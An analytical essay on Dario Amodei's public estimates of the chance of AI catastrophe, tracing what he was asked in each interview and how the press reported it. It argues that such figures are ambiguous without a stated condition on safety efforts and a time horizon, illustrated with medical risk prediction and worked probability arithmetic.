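# What Dario Amodei's AI catastrophe estimates assume and what period they cover

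## What a probability of catastrophe can leave unsaid

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He trained as a biophysicist and became vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He has built some of the most capable AI systems while warning publicly that such systems could do enormous harm. He said "we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a September 2026 interview.

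In October 2023, Amodei put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent, a few months after Fortune (2023) had quoted him at 10 or 20 percent. In September 2025, he put it at 25 percent in an on-stage interview that Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports. In the press accounts, he did not say whether these figures already allowed for efforts to prevent the catastrophe, or what period they covered.

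Anyone who uses the figures needs to know what safety work they assume and what period they cover. Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to fund research on AI safety. If Amodei meant that a 25 percent chance remains after all the safety work he expects, he has already counted on a good deal of research, and the legislator has to look for something beyond it. If he meant the chance when nobody does any more safety work, the research might remove most of the danger. Amodei does think that what people do affects the outcome. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. The estimate also needs a deadline, because without one nobody could look back in 2040 and judge how well it had held up.

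### A shorthand with no fixed meaning

Amodei gave his 2025 figure when the interviewer asked for his **p(doom)**, a term he said he hated. The term is informal shorthand for the probability a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe. It started around 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

People who use the term disagree on what counts as doom. Some mean literal human extinction, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives a definition in its *List of p(doom) values* that is broad enough to include a novel biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, or a nuclear war set off by AI.

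People who give a probability of doom also differ in the period they mean and the conditions they assume. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wanted people to drop the term because it can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that everyone dies shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can). A reader commenting on King's post imagined a conversation between Alice, whose p(doom) is 90 percent, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5 percent. Both think humanity will very probably lose control to AI. Alice counts that as doom but Bob counts only extinction, so Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in control.

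Probability estimates can still show when people disagree widely. Scribner quotes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, as rating doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Different definitions of doom are very unlikely to explain that gap, and Amodei clearly holds neither view. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. When one person says 10 percent and another says 25, or one person says both at different times, the whole gap could come from a difference in what they were estimating.

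### Forecasts and conditions

Medical researchers have had to sort out a very similar confusion. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) ask in *Prediction meets causal inference* what doctors mean by "a patient's risk". It could be the risk without treatment, the risk under current standard treatment, or something else, and for many online risk calculators it is hard to tell which.

The chance that a patient dies is an **unconditional forecast**, a probability that takes account of everything the speaker expects to happen. A doctor who gives one considers which treatment the patient will probably get, how well it tends to work, and whether the patient might refuse it. The chance that the patient dies *if untreated* is a **conditional estimate**, which applies only if a stated condition is true. The doctor's unconditional forecast accounts for treatment, although the word "unconditional"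 can suggest that it doesn't.

In *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) used the records of 22,251 Covid-19 patients in Dutch hospitals to estimate the risk for a 75-year-old man with two medical conditions. His unconditional chance of death within 28 days, whether or not he went into intensive care, was 40 percent. When they counted only deaths that came before any intensive care, the figure fell to 33 percent. When they counted a move to intensive care as a bad outcome in itself, it rose to 46 percent. They also estimated his chance of death if nobody ever took him into intensive care, and got 39 percent. They don't believe that figure, because it would mean intensive care did him no good. The true value should be above 40 percent, but their data lacked things like oxygen levels, which affect both who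 gets an intensive care bed and who dies. This untreated risk was the hardest of the four to estimate, since most hospitals don't withhold treatment to measure it.

Specialists make this mistake too. Prosepe and colleagues reviewed 33 published models for predicting Covid-19 patients' outcomes. The developers of 21 recommended using them for treatment decisions without having done the analysis such decisions require. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that if a forecast already assumes treatment and a doctor reads it as the risk without treatment, the doctor will underestimate that risk and may withhold the drug that lowered the forecast.

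Some people who argue about AI risk have asked for the same distinction. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post, reproduces a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for decades. One of his objections is that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning a probability tied to a particular course of action. The post proposes a more modest fix, separating the risk of building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon with present techniques from the overall risk. A commenter replied that even this would fail in practice, because one person would quote the present-techniques number and another would take it for a prediction.

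### Four readings of Amodei's figure

Amodei's 25 percent could be an unconditional forecast, meaning that he took into account everything he expected to happen, including future safety research and laws. In that case, the risk would be lower than 25 percent if governments and companies did better than he expected, and higher if they did worse.

On the **current-efforts reading**, he assumed that safety work and regulation would stay roughly at the level they were at when he spoke, and would not grow to meet more capable systems. The date of the remark therefore matters, because "current" refers to different efforts in October 2023 than in September 2025.

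Under the **no-further-effort reading**, the figure describes what happens if nobody does more to prevent catastrophe. Existing safeguards stay in place, but the work of adding to them stops, whereas under the current-efforts reading that work continues at its present level. It is hard to say exactly what would have to stop, because some work may both improve a product and reduce the risk of catastrophe. A company that trains its model not to delete customers' files may be doing both.

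Finally, the figure could be conditional only on someone building **powerful AI**, Amodei's term for AI that exceeds leading human experts in most fields and can work autonomously. The estimate would then exclude futures in which people fail to build it or decide not to, but still account for the safety work he expects in the remaining futures. If someone doubts that today's methods lead to such systems, their conditional estimate could be far higher than their unconditional one. Amodei's two estimates are probably close. He wrote in January 2026 that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which suggests he sees little chance of a future without powerful AI.

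If safety efforts help, and if Amodei expected them to grow, his unconditional forecast should be the lowest of the three estimates, his current-efforts estimate the next lowest, and his no-further-effort estimate the highest. Both assumptions are natural for the head of a company that funds safety research, but a speaker who expected governments to lose interest could put the unconditional forecast above the current-efforts estimate.

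A probability of catastrophe can depend heavily on one action that people are expected to take. In PauseAI's list, the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives his own p(doom) as 40 percent, with a note that the remaining 60 percent consists largely of "we can pause". If he had assumed that nobody pauses, his estimate would have been much higher, even though his opinion of AI would have been the same.

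### By when

A **time horizon** is the period within which an event must happen to count. Medical forecasters routinely state theirs. The Dutch Covid estimates covered 28 days, and QRISK3, a calculator that van Geloven and colleagues discuss, estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. People who state a p(doom) often give no horizon, and PauseAI says this makes the values on its list harder to compare.

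When an estimate states the period it covers, that period often ends at a set date. According to the forum thread *Why is Toby Ord’s likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that humanity dies out because of AI at one in ten this century. Scribner reproduces a chart from a survey by MIT researchers and the University of Queensland, in which experts estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm from 2025 to 2030 "under the current business path". The chart gives 21.5 percent for harm from dangerous AI capabilities. That is similar to Amodei's figure, but his lacks a stated period and condition.

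The period an estimate covers can also be a transition, such as the arrival of powerful AI and the few years after it. Nobody knows when that period will start. Two people could both put the chance of disaster during the transition at one in four but disagree by decades about when the transition will come, and so about whether the risk falls on them or on their grandchildren.

The speaker may also mean the chance that a catastrophe *ever* happens. King says that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future. For the same event and conditions, an "ever" probability can't be lower than one with an end date, since it covers the same years and all later ones. Surviving to any given date can't refute it, because the catastrophe could still come later.

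Each of these depends on the **annual risk**, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A small annual risk can add up to a large total over a century, just as a driver who is very unlikely to crash this year may well crash at some point in a lifetime of driving. The annual risk can also change over time. Someone who thinks the danger lies in the transition will expect it to rise as powerful AI approaches and fall once humanity has come through safely, while someone who expects every new generation of systems to bring new dangers may not expect it to fall at all.

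Readers can easily confuse a risk per year, a risk per event and a risk over no stated period. PauseAI's list of expert estimates includes some everyday dangers for comparison, among them the yearly risk of a shark attack and the risk from a year of weekly BASE jumps. Amodei's entry sits directly above one trigger pull of Russian roulette. The two percentages are close, but the result of a trigger pull is known within a second, while Amodei's estimate has no stated period.

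### Same beliefs, different numbers

Suppose two engineers, Ines and Tom, agree completely about AI. Both expect powerful AI in the early 2030s. Both think the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would be 40 percent if all safety work stopped today, but they put it at 10 percent because they expect the work to continue and improve. A reporter asks Ines how likely a catastrophe is by 2050, and she says 10 percent. A parliamentary committee asks Tom how likely one is by 2050 if nobody does any more safety work, and he says 40 percent. If newspapers report only the two numbers, Ines will seem like an optimist and Tom a pessimist. A week later, someone asks Ines about the chance of a catastrophe before 2030, and she says 1 percent, because she doesn't expect the dangerous systems to exist by then. Her views are the same as before, but anyone who compares her two answers without the dates will think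 she has changed her mind.

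## Establishing what Amodei said and what he was asked

Amodei has publicly given a number for the risk at least three times, at a Fortune conference in July 2023, on a podcast in October 2023 and at an Axios event in September 2025. In a Bloomberg interview released in June 2026, the interviewer gave him a range, and he answered as though it were his. All four answers were spoken, and each interviewer asked something different, so a usable record has to include the questions.

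### Two remarks in 2023

Amodei gave the earliest figure on July 10, 2023, at the Fortune Brainstorm Tech conference in Deer Valley, Utah. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn asked him about existential risk from AI, and Amodei sorted his worries into short-term, medium-term and long-term ones. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports no number from that part of the conversation. Amodei gave the figure when Kahn asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist.

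Amodei guessed that things would "go really well". He added that "there's a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". In the same sentence, he said it was "incumbent on us" to make sure it didn't.

Kahn had asked about his outlook, and Amodei seems to have given a number to show how optimistic he was. He said "maybe" and offered two round numbers, so reporting his answer as "a range of 10 to 20 percent" makes it look more carefully worked out than it was. It's also unclear what "this" and "go wrong" covered. They had been discussing existential risk, so Amodei may have meant extinction, but Kahn's second question was about AI in general, which could go wrong in many ways that don't kill everyone.

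In the quoted answer, Amodei gives no deadline and states no explicit condition. He comes closest to a condition in his remark about what is incumbent on us, which at least shows that he thought people could still prevent the bad outcome.

Oreskovic is a good source for the wording because he was an editor at the magazine that ran the conference, published his article that same night, and quoted the answer directly. But he chose which sentences to quote, so we can't rule out from his article that Amodei qualified the figure a moment later.

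The range of 10 to 25 percent comes from *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, an episode of the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show released on October 6, 2023. The host, Logan Bartlett, invests in software companies at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures. Judging by their titles, two chapters of the 109-minute episode might contain the figure. "Will AI destroy humanity?" starts at 59:25 and lasts 35 seconds, and "Probability of AI Catastrophe" starts at 1:38:03 and lasts almost three minutes.

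The range goes with the later chapter. Pairing the range with the earlier title would turn an estimate of catastrophe into an estimate of human extinction. Neither title should be taken as Bartlett's question, since a chapter title labels a stretch of conversation and may not match anything he said.

The published listing contains no quotations, and the exact words matter more here than for any of the other figures. If Amodei said something like "if this technology is developed", he made the range conditional on somebody building it. If he also gave a figure for the good outcome, his phrasing might show whether he allowed for outcomes in between. A writer can report the range, the show and the date with some confidence. Quoting the answer, or saying that Amodei attached no condition to it, requires first listening from 1:38:03 and transcribing the whole exchange.

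Nothing in the episode's listing connects Amodei's 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe to 2030, though the words "Through 2030" in the title could also mislead readers into thinking that he meant by that year. The show's description ties the predictions to the AI industry in "2024, 2025, and beyond", and the probability has its own chapter, about 16 minutes after the chapter on 2024 predictions begins.

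### On stage with Axios in 2025

The 25 percent figure comes from the Axios AI+ DC Summit on September 17, 2025. Jim VandeHei, co-founder and chief executive of Axios, interviewed Amodei and Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder and the company's head of policy.

Axios described VandeHei's question in two ways. In its article, Axios wrote that he asked for Amodei's "(p)doom number", meaning the probability that things go badly with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". In a social media post, which Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reproduces, Axios wrote that he asked what probability Amodei would give that AI "ends in disaster", which could include outcomes much less severe than the destruction of humanity. Neither version quotes VandeHei directly, so the wording of the question is less certain than the wording of the answer.

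"I really hate that term," Amodei told VandeHei, before giving his estimate in his own words: "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly." He put the chance that things go "really, really well" at 75 percent. The 25 percent figure therefore applies to "really, really badly," which is vague, and not to the definition that Axios supplied for its readers.

The two numbers add up to 100, which leaves no room for a future in which AI is merely useful, or a disappointment. Amodei can hardly have meant that literally, because less than two months earlier, on Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), he had put the chance that AI progress stalls within two years at 20 or 25 percent. A stall would lead to something in between, at least for a while. His answer to VandeHei looks like a rough division of the future into good and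 bad that leaves out the middle for brevity, so it would be unwise to treat either number as very precise.

Amodei gave no period for the catastrophe. He said in the same interview that white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, but that was a forecast about employment. The accounts of the interview don't mention any condition on the 25 percent estimate either. Axios paraphrases him as saying that being realistic about the dangers is key to a good outcome, which suggests that he thought the odds could change. He didn't say whether the estimate already accounted for such a change.

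The evidence for this answer is the strongest of the four. Axios hosted the event, published the quotation and posted it again with its account of the question. Other outlets repeated the quotation. The only real doubt is about what VandeHei asked.

### A range that the interviewer supplied

Some people also claim that Amodei repeated the 25 percent figure in the spring of 2026. The closest match is an interview with Emily Chang for Bloomberg's program *The Circuit*. Bloomberg Originals released *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* on June 10, 2026, and a 70-minute version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a week later. In the longer version, Amodei discusses Anthropic's growth over the first quarter of 2026, so the interview probably took place in April, May or early June. That timing fits the claim, but the content of the interview matches it less closely.

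Chang brings up the number in Bloomberg Originals' broadcast, telling Amodei, "You've said there's roughly a 10% to 25% chance of civilizational collapse," and asking whether something Anthropic built might cause it. Amodei says he certainly hopes not, then explains where "that probability" comes from: the technology exists, the world has many countries and many companies, and new companies appear if existing ones leave a gap. He says half of what Anthropic does is to reduce the risk as much as it can, though the risk will never be zero. He compares Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its rivals but still can't guarantee that its planes will never crash.

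Chang answered that if a plane had a 25 percent chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on that plane". According to *Dario Amodei's full picture*, The AI Corner's newsletter article about the program, Amodei agreed, said that "25% is too high", and added that Anthropic was trying to make the probability much lower.

When Amodei said "25% is too high," he was agreeing with Chang that nobody should be content with such a risk, and he added that his company wanted to bring it down. Quoted on its own, the remark could look like evidence that he had lowered his estimate, but his next sentence makes that very unlikely.

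Amodei treated the range as his own. He called it "that probability", explained its causes, and did not correct Chang, though he easily could have. This is weaker evidence than a new estimate would be, because he was answering Chang's question about whether Anthropic might be to blame. People often let an interviewer's summary of their views stand when it is close enough, and he may not have reconsidered the number. The phrase "civilizational collapse" was also Chang's.

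The AI Corner newsletter exaggerates the exchange. It prints Chang's line about the plane and Amodei's reply as a single quotation, so her 25 percent figure appears to be his. It also says that reducing the risk is "half of Anthropic's operating budget". Amodei said it was half of what the company does and didn't mention a budget.

CEOInterviews.AI, a site that publishes interview transcripts and summaries, has a similar problem. In its summary of the 70-minute version, the site says Amodei reaffirmed a 10 to 25 percent chance of civilizational collapse, but its timings suggest that Chang gave the figure. The site places it at 1:05:49, 40 seconds after she asks whether he sees parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer. In the shorter broadcast, she recites the range 34 seconds after the same question, and Amodei begins his answer 14 seconds later. The site's list of numbers also includes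 a figure for military targets that Chang quoted from a US official, so a number's presence there doesn't mean Amodei said it.

Reposted copies of the interview add to the confusion. CEOInterviews.AI describes Amodei as "reaffirming" the range in one such copy, Moconomy's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), but elsewhere describes him as merely "mentioning" it there. The site also dates a copy of the shorter program, Moconomy's *Inside Anthropic* (2026), to November 11, 2024, which can't be right because the program covers events from 2026. Anyone who trusted that date would think Amodei had discussed civilizational collapse with Chang ten months before he spoke to VandeHei. Several web pages that seem to record separate statements may all come from one conversation.

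In the mid-2026 interview, Amodei didn't dispute the range of 10 to 25 percent that Chang attributed to him. He didn't volunteer 25 percent again, so the Axios interview is the better source for that number.

### Since September 2026

Amodei spoke in public often in the autumn of 2026. *The making of Anthropic* heads a profile of him on CEOInterviews.AI, which also summarizes his other appearances. In September he addressed the UN Security Council and described two main dangers: people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons, and humans losing control of increasingly capable models. He joined other technology executives at the White House for the signing of an accord on safe development. On November 13 he talked with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, and on November 19 he spoke at the Nasdaq stock exchange as Anthropic went public.

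The profile has no new probability from any of these occasions. Amodei talked about what Anthropic would do, and promised at the Nasdaq that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems". Summaries and short extracts can easily miss a number mentioned in passing, so a full recording may contain a new figure. For now, the latest figure he clearly volunteered is the one he gave VandeHei in September 2025.

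Journalists have kept using Amodei's old estimates. On September 9, 2026, Axios published two articles with different versions. Scribner put the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10 to 25 percent. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) used the 25 percent that Amodei had given Axios the year before, and placed it after an estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton was answering a narrower question, the chance that AI causes human extinction, and readers will probably assume that Amodei was answering it too. The two versions of Amodei's estimate come from answers he gave about two years apart.

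### How the figures changed in print

When Axios published the 25 percent figure, it also reported that Amodei had publicly given 25 percent as his p(doom) before. His statements from 2023 don't support that. In July he said 10 or 20 percent, and in October he gave a range of 10 to 25 percent. Treating the top of that range as his estimate is as wrong as treating the bottom as his estimate, which would suggest that he had since more than doubled it.

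Other outlets changed the event Amodei's estimate refers to. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* quotes him accurately, but its opening paragraph says he gave a 25 percent chance of "a society-ending disaster". The writer later explains "really, really badly" with a list that includes existential risks, badly misused AI and threats to societal systems, without quoting Amodei to support it. The list may be a fair guess at what he meant, but a disaster that threatens societal systems needn't end society, so the article applies the same percentage to two different events.

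Windows Central strayed further from what Amodei said, in two incompatible ways. The body of its article describes the figure as a 25 percent chance "of AI dooming us all", while the headline has him warning of a 25 percent chance that AI "could threaten job losses and security risks". In the same interview, he said he thought AI might well cause job losses within five years, but he didn't give them a 25 percent probability. The headline also includes the phrase "raising the 'probability of doom'", which a reader could take to mean that his estimate had gone up.

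Amodei has complained about this kind of treatment, although he was talking about his jobs forecasts. In the longer Bloomberg Originals interview with Chang, he said that his statements "always get cut out of context to three seconds". According to him, he had offered the jobs figure as an order of magnitude for how extreme things could get, and had said he didn't know what would happen. He may well think of his catastrophe figures the same way. It would be natural for him to switch between 10 or 20 percent, a range of 10 to 25 percent and a flat 25 percent if he was only trying to convey roughly how big the risk is.

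Some of his other numbers are easy to mistake for the catastrophe estimate. The 20 or 25 percent he gave on Big Technology Podcast was the chance that AI progress stops, which would probably make a catastrophe less likely, or at least delay it. Windows Central also reports that he predicted unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. That is a share of workers, but the figures are almost the same as the chance of AI going wrong that he gave Kahn in 2023.

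### The four statements

The dates for the podcast and the Bloomberg program are release dates.

| Date and setting | Question | Figure | Stated condition | Stated period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2023, Fortune Brainstorm Tech | Is he ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI? | "Maybe 10% or 20%" that "this will go wrong" | None in the quoted answer | None in the quoted answer |
| October 6, 2023, The Logan Bartlett Show | Exact question unconfirmed; the chapter title is "Probability of AI Catastrophe" | 10 to 25 percent | Unconfirmed; needs checking against the recording | Unconfirmed; "Through 2030" in the episode title is not a deadline for the estimate |
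| September 17, 2025, Axios AI+ DC Summit | What is his p(doom)? (Axios also described this as the chance that AI "ends in disaster") | 25 percent "really, really badly", 75 percent "really, really well" | None in the published accounts | None in the published accounts |
| June 10, 2026, Bloomberg's *The Circuit* | Could something Anthropic built cause the collapse? | 10 to 25 percent, which Chang stated and Amodei did not dispute | None | None |

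## Deciding whether the figures already allow for safety efforts

Amodei stated no condition in the answers quoted in the press, so he may have been giving an unconditional forecast. He may also have had a condition in mind and left it out, as people often do in conversation. His phrasing and the essays he published in 2026 offer some clues.

### What the wording suggests

Amodei's sentence, "There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly," has no "if" in it. Taken literally, the figure already allows for whatever people may do about AI, just as a 25 percent chance of rain allows for whatever the wind may do. Neither version of VandeHei's question that Axios published contains an "if" either.

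Speakers can add a condition to an estimate in a few words. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI. He put his p(doom) at 50 percent, "especially given the approach we are taking right now", which leans towards a current-efforts reading. Amodei added no similar condition, though he was speaking on stage and may not have weighed every word.

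A warning, unlike a weather forecast, usually describes what will happen if people carry on as they are. When a woman tells her neighbour there's a good chance he'll fall off his ladder, she means that he'll fall if he keeps leaning sideways. If he climbs down, she wasn't wrong. Amodei often speaks to warn people. Fortune (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025, shortly before he spoke to VandeHei, he said he feels obligated to warn about AI's risks "because we can have such a good world if we get everything right". If the 25 percent was a warning of the same kind as the woman's, the current-efforts reading is correct, and the missing "if" proves little, since people often leave it out of warnings.

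But the remark in Fortune also gives some support to reading his estimate as an unconditional forecast. Amodei thought a very good world depended on getting everything right, and weeks later he put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75 percent. If he meant both, he expected people to get most things right, so his 75 percent already included a prediction of how well they would act. This inference is weak, since it relies on two spoken remarks from different interviews and "everything" was surely an exaggeration.

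The two figures Amodei gave VandeHei would add up to 100 percent under any condition, so their total isn't evidence that his forecast was unconditional. A doctor who gives an untreated patient a 40 percent chance of dying must also give a 60 percent chance of surviving untreated. The total does suggest that Amodei left out futures in which AI progress stalls. He may have assumed that powerful AI arrives and still allowed for all the safety work he expected along the way.

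Amodei has said that people have to prevent harm from AI, but we can't tell from these remarks whether his 10 or 20 percent already allows for their efforts. In July 2023, he said it was "incumbent on us" to make sure that AI didn't go wrong. Oreskovic also quotes him as saying that language models have some bad uses and that "we have to find them and prevent them". Neither remark says whether he expects people to succeed. Similarly, a surgeon who says "there's a 10 percent chance she won't survive the operation, and it's our job to make sure she does" could already have counted the team's best work in the 10 percent.

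His 2026 interview with Emily Chang is more useful. He attributed the probability to things Anthropic can't control, such as other countries and companies, and compared his own company to a very safe airline. He seems to be describing the risk that remains while Anthropic does its best, which would mean his forecast already allows for at least his own company's safety work.

A little later in the same conversation, though, he said that Anthropic was trying to make the probability much lower. Strictly speaking, that's an odd thing to say about an unconditional forecast. If Amodei's figure already included everything Anthropic was going to do, Anthropic couldn't expect to lower it by doing those things. Suppose a student plans to study for three weeks and, counting on that, puts her chance of failing an exam at 10 percent. Studying as planned for a week gives her no reason to lower the number.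 But Amodei probably wasn't speaking strictly, and his essays suggest a simpler explanation.

### What Amodei has written about choices and risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) recalls how he decided whether to work on AI. He thought people could change the size of the risk by what they did, so it was fundamentally wrong to imagine, as some people did, that building AI was like rolling "grim cosmic dice, with some fixed, random probability of disaster". He therefore had to ask how to build AI, as well as whether to build it.

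Amodei says that whether someone can use an AI system to make a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether humans lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-made AI can also help defend people against AI that others have built carelessly. He accepts that nobody can bring the risks to zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small".

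Amodei published this after giving all of his figures, but he says he reached the view before he helped found Anthropic in 2021. He may be misremembering, and as the head of an AI company he has a motive to believe that careful companies make AI safe. Still, his July 2023 remark about what was incumbent on people fits his account, so he very likely thought the risk could be changed when he gave his first estimate.

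Amodei also explains that he wanted Anthropic to publish safety techniques other companies could adopt, and to attract staff by behaving responsibly, so that its rivals would have to match it. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. The goal was to make the overall risk lower than it would have been without Anthropic. He probably had this comparison in mind when he told Chang that the company was trying to lower the probability. If so, the remark is compatible with an unconditional forecast.

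*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, is the closest he has come in writing to a conditional estimate. He writes that if people act "decisively and carefully", they can overcome the risks, and "I would even say our odds are good". He gives no number, and he says elsewhere that he doesn't mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He probably thinks that the chance of catastrophe after such action is well below 25 percent, since he later claimed that the right choices can make the risks very small. Good odds could also mean 75 percent, in which case the 25 percent he gave VandeHei might be the risk that remains even if people act well, but that is hard to reconcile with his later claim.

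Amodei thinks people need to do more about AI's risks than they are doing now. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which draws on an advance copy of his essay, reports that he is optimistic only if AI leaders and governments take the threats more seriously than they do today. The "only if" is Axios' wording, but Amodei himself writes that "we will need to step up our efforts if we want to succeed". He has also complained about how slowly governments react. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the meeting of AI and political institutions to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a full day to say hello.

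This makes the current-efforts reading less likely. Someone who thinks people must do more to succeed would hardly give a 75 percent chance of things going "really, really well" without that increase in effort. The comparison is imperfect because he wrote the essay four months after the Axios interview and could have grown more worried in between.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) considers what would happen if AI companies slowed down enough to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If they used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, he writes that "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". In 2023, he had seen little sense in slowing down. His claim depends on people gaining the time and using it well, and he doesn't say how likely he thinks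 either is.

### How a forecast can depend on choices

These essays are consistent with the 25 percent figure being an unconditional forecast. Even if the right choices would make the risk very small, Amodei doesn't know which choices people will make. An unconditional forecast accounts for that uncertainty by averaging the risk over the choices people might make, with more weight on the likelier ones. He could therefore have reached 25 percent without assuming that people will make the wrong choices.

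Let D stand for catastrophe and S for adequate safety effort. P(D) is the overall chance of catastrophe, and P(S) is the chance that people make an adequate effort. P(D|S) is the chance of catastrophe if they do, and P(D|not S) is the chance if they don't. Then:

P(D) = P(D|S)P(S) + P(D|not S)(1 − P(S))

Here is an invented example, with numbers that don't come from Amodei. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 3 percent with adequate effort and 50 percent without it. The overall risk is then 25 percent when P(S) is about 0.53:

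0.03 × 0.53 + 0.50 × 0.47 ≈ 0.25

Someone with these beliefs could sincerely write that the right choices would make the risk very small, and that the odds are good if people act carefully. They could also tell an interviewer, without conditions, that there's a 25 percent chance of things going really, really badly, because they would think the world is only slightly more likely than not to do enough.

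The formula is also consistent with the September essay. If slower development raised the chance of adequate effort in the example from 53 to 80 percent, the overall risk would fall from 25 percent to about 12. So someone whose unconditional forecast is 25 percent can believe that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as long as they aren't already counting on that time.

Very different beliefs can produce the same overall figure. All of the numbers below are invented.

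| Risk with adequate effort | Risk without adequate effort | Chance of adequate effort | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | Any | 25% |
| 15% | 35% | 50% | 25% |
| 3% | 50% | 53% | 25% |
| 1% | 90% | 73% | 25% |

Someone who believes the top row thinks that safety work makes no difference and the outcome is a matter of chance, a view Amodei rejects. Someone who believes the bottom row thinks that catastrophe is almost certain unless people prevent it, but is fairly confident that they will. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view of the danger in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical review of the January essay. If AI doesn't get out of control, he writes, "it will be because we acted wisely and stopped it from happening". Amodei thinks models could develop dangerous goals or personalities, but he rejects the claim that something will go wrong by default. His beliefs about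 the danger of losing control of AI, at least, are probably closer to the middle rows.

Amodei has also written a little about how likely adequate effort is. In the January essay, he says he is encouraged by the thousands of researchers working to understand and steer AI models, and sees "a good chance that those efforts bear fruit in time to matter". But he also reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even the export controls and modest regulations that Anthropic asked for, and he worries most about the least responsible companies. He evidently thinks safety efforts could succeed or fail, and if he answered VandeHei's question with that in mind, he would have had to weigh both possibilities, as in the formula.

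People can also disagree about what counts as adequate. In the November essay, Amodei suggests that the law should require a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, nobody could use the model to improve future ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude models will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days for each would then delay that point by 84 days, and he calls even this calculation optimistic.

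On Häggström's assumptions, the legal waiting period would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. So a forecaster who shares Amodei's view of what is adequate might put P(S) much higher if they expect legislation than if they expect companies to act alone. Häggström wouldn't consider either version adequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop.

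### What 25 percent would mean on the other readings

The same kind of arithmetic shows how much depends on the choice of reading. Suppose Amodei meant that the risk is 25 percent if safety efforts stay at the level they had reached when he spoke. Keep the invented 3 percent risk with adequate effort and the 53 percent chance that people make that effort, and assume that efforts otherwise stay where they were. His unconditional forecast would then be much lower than the figure he gave:

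0.03 × 0.53 + 0.25 × 0.47 ≈ 0.13

Now suppose he meant that the risk is 25 percent if nobody does any more to prevent catastrophe. Work at the present level would presumably reduce that somewhat, say to 12 percent. With everything else unchanged, his unconditional forecast would be about 7 percent:

0.03 × 0.53 + 0.12 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07

In this example, the same quotation could come from someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25, 13 or 7 percent. Other inputs would change the gaps between these figures, but an unconditional forecast of 25 percent is the most alarming of the three possibilities if safety efforts help and Amodei expected them to grow.

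On the current-efforts reading, each figure also assumes the safeguards that existed when Amodei gave it. Since mid-2025, Anthropic has run classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei says they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. His 2023 estimates would assume a future without those classifiers, while his 2025 estimate would include them. None of these estimates would reflect safety efforts as of December 2026, because Anthropic has since begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

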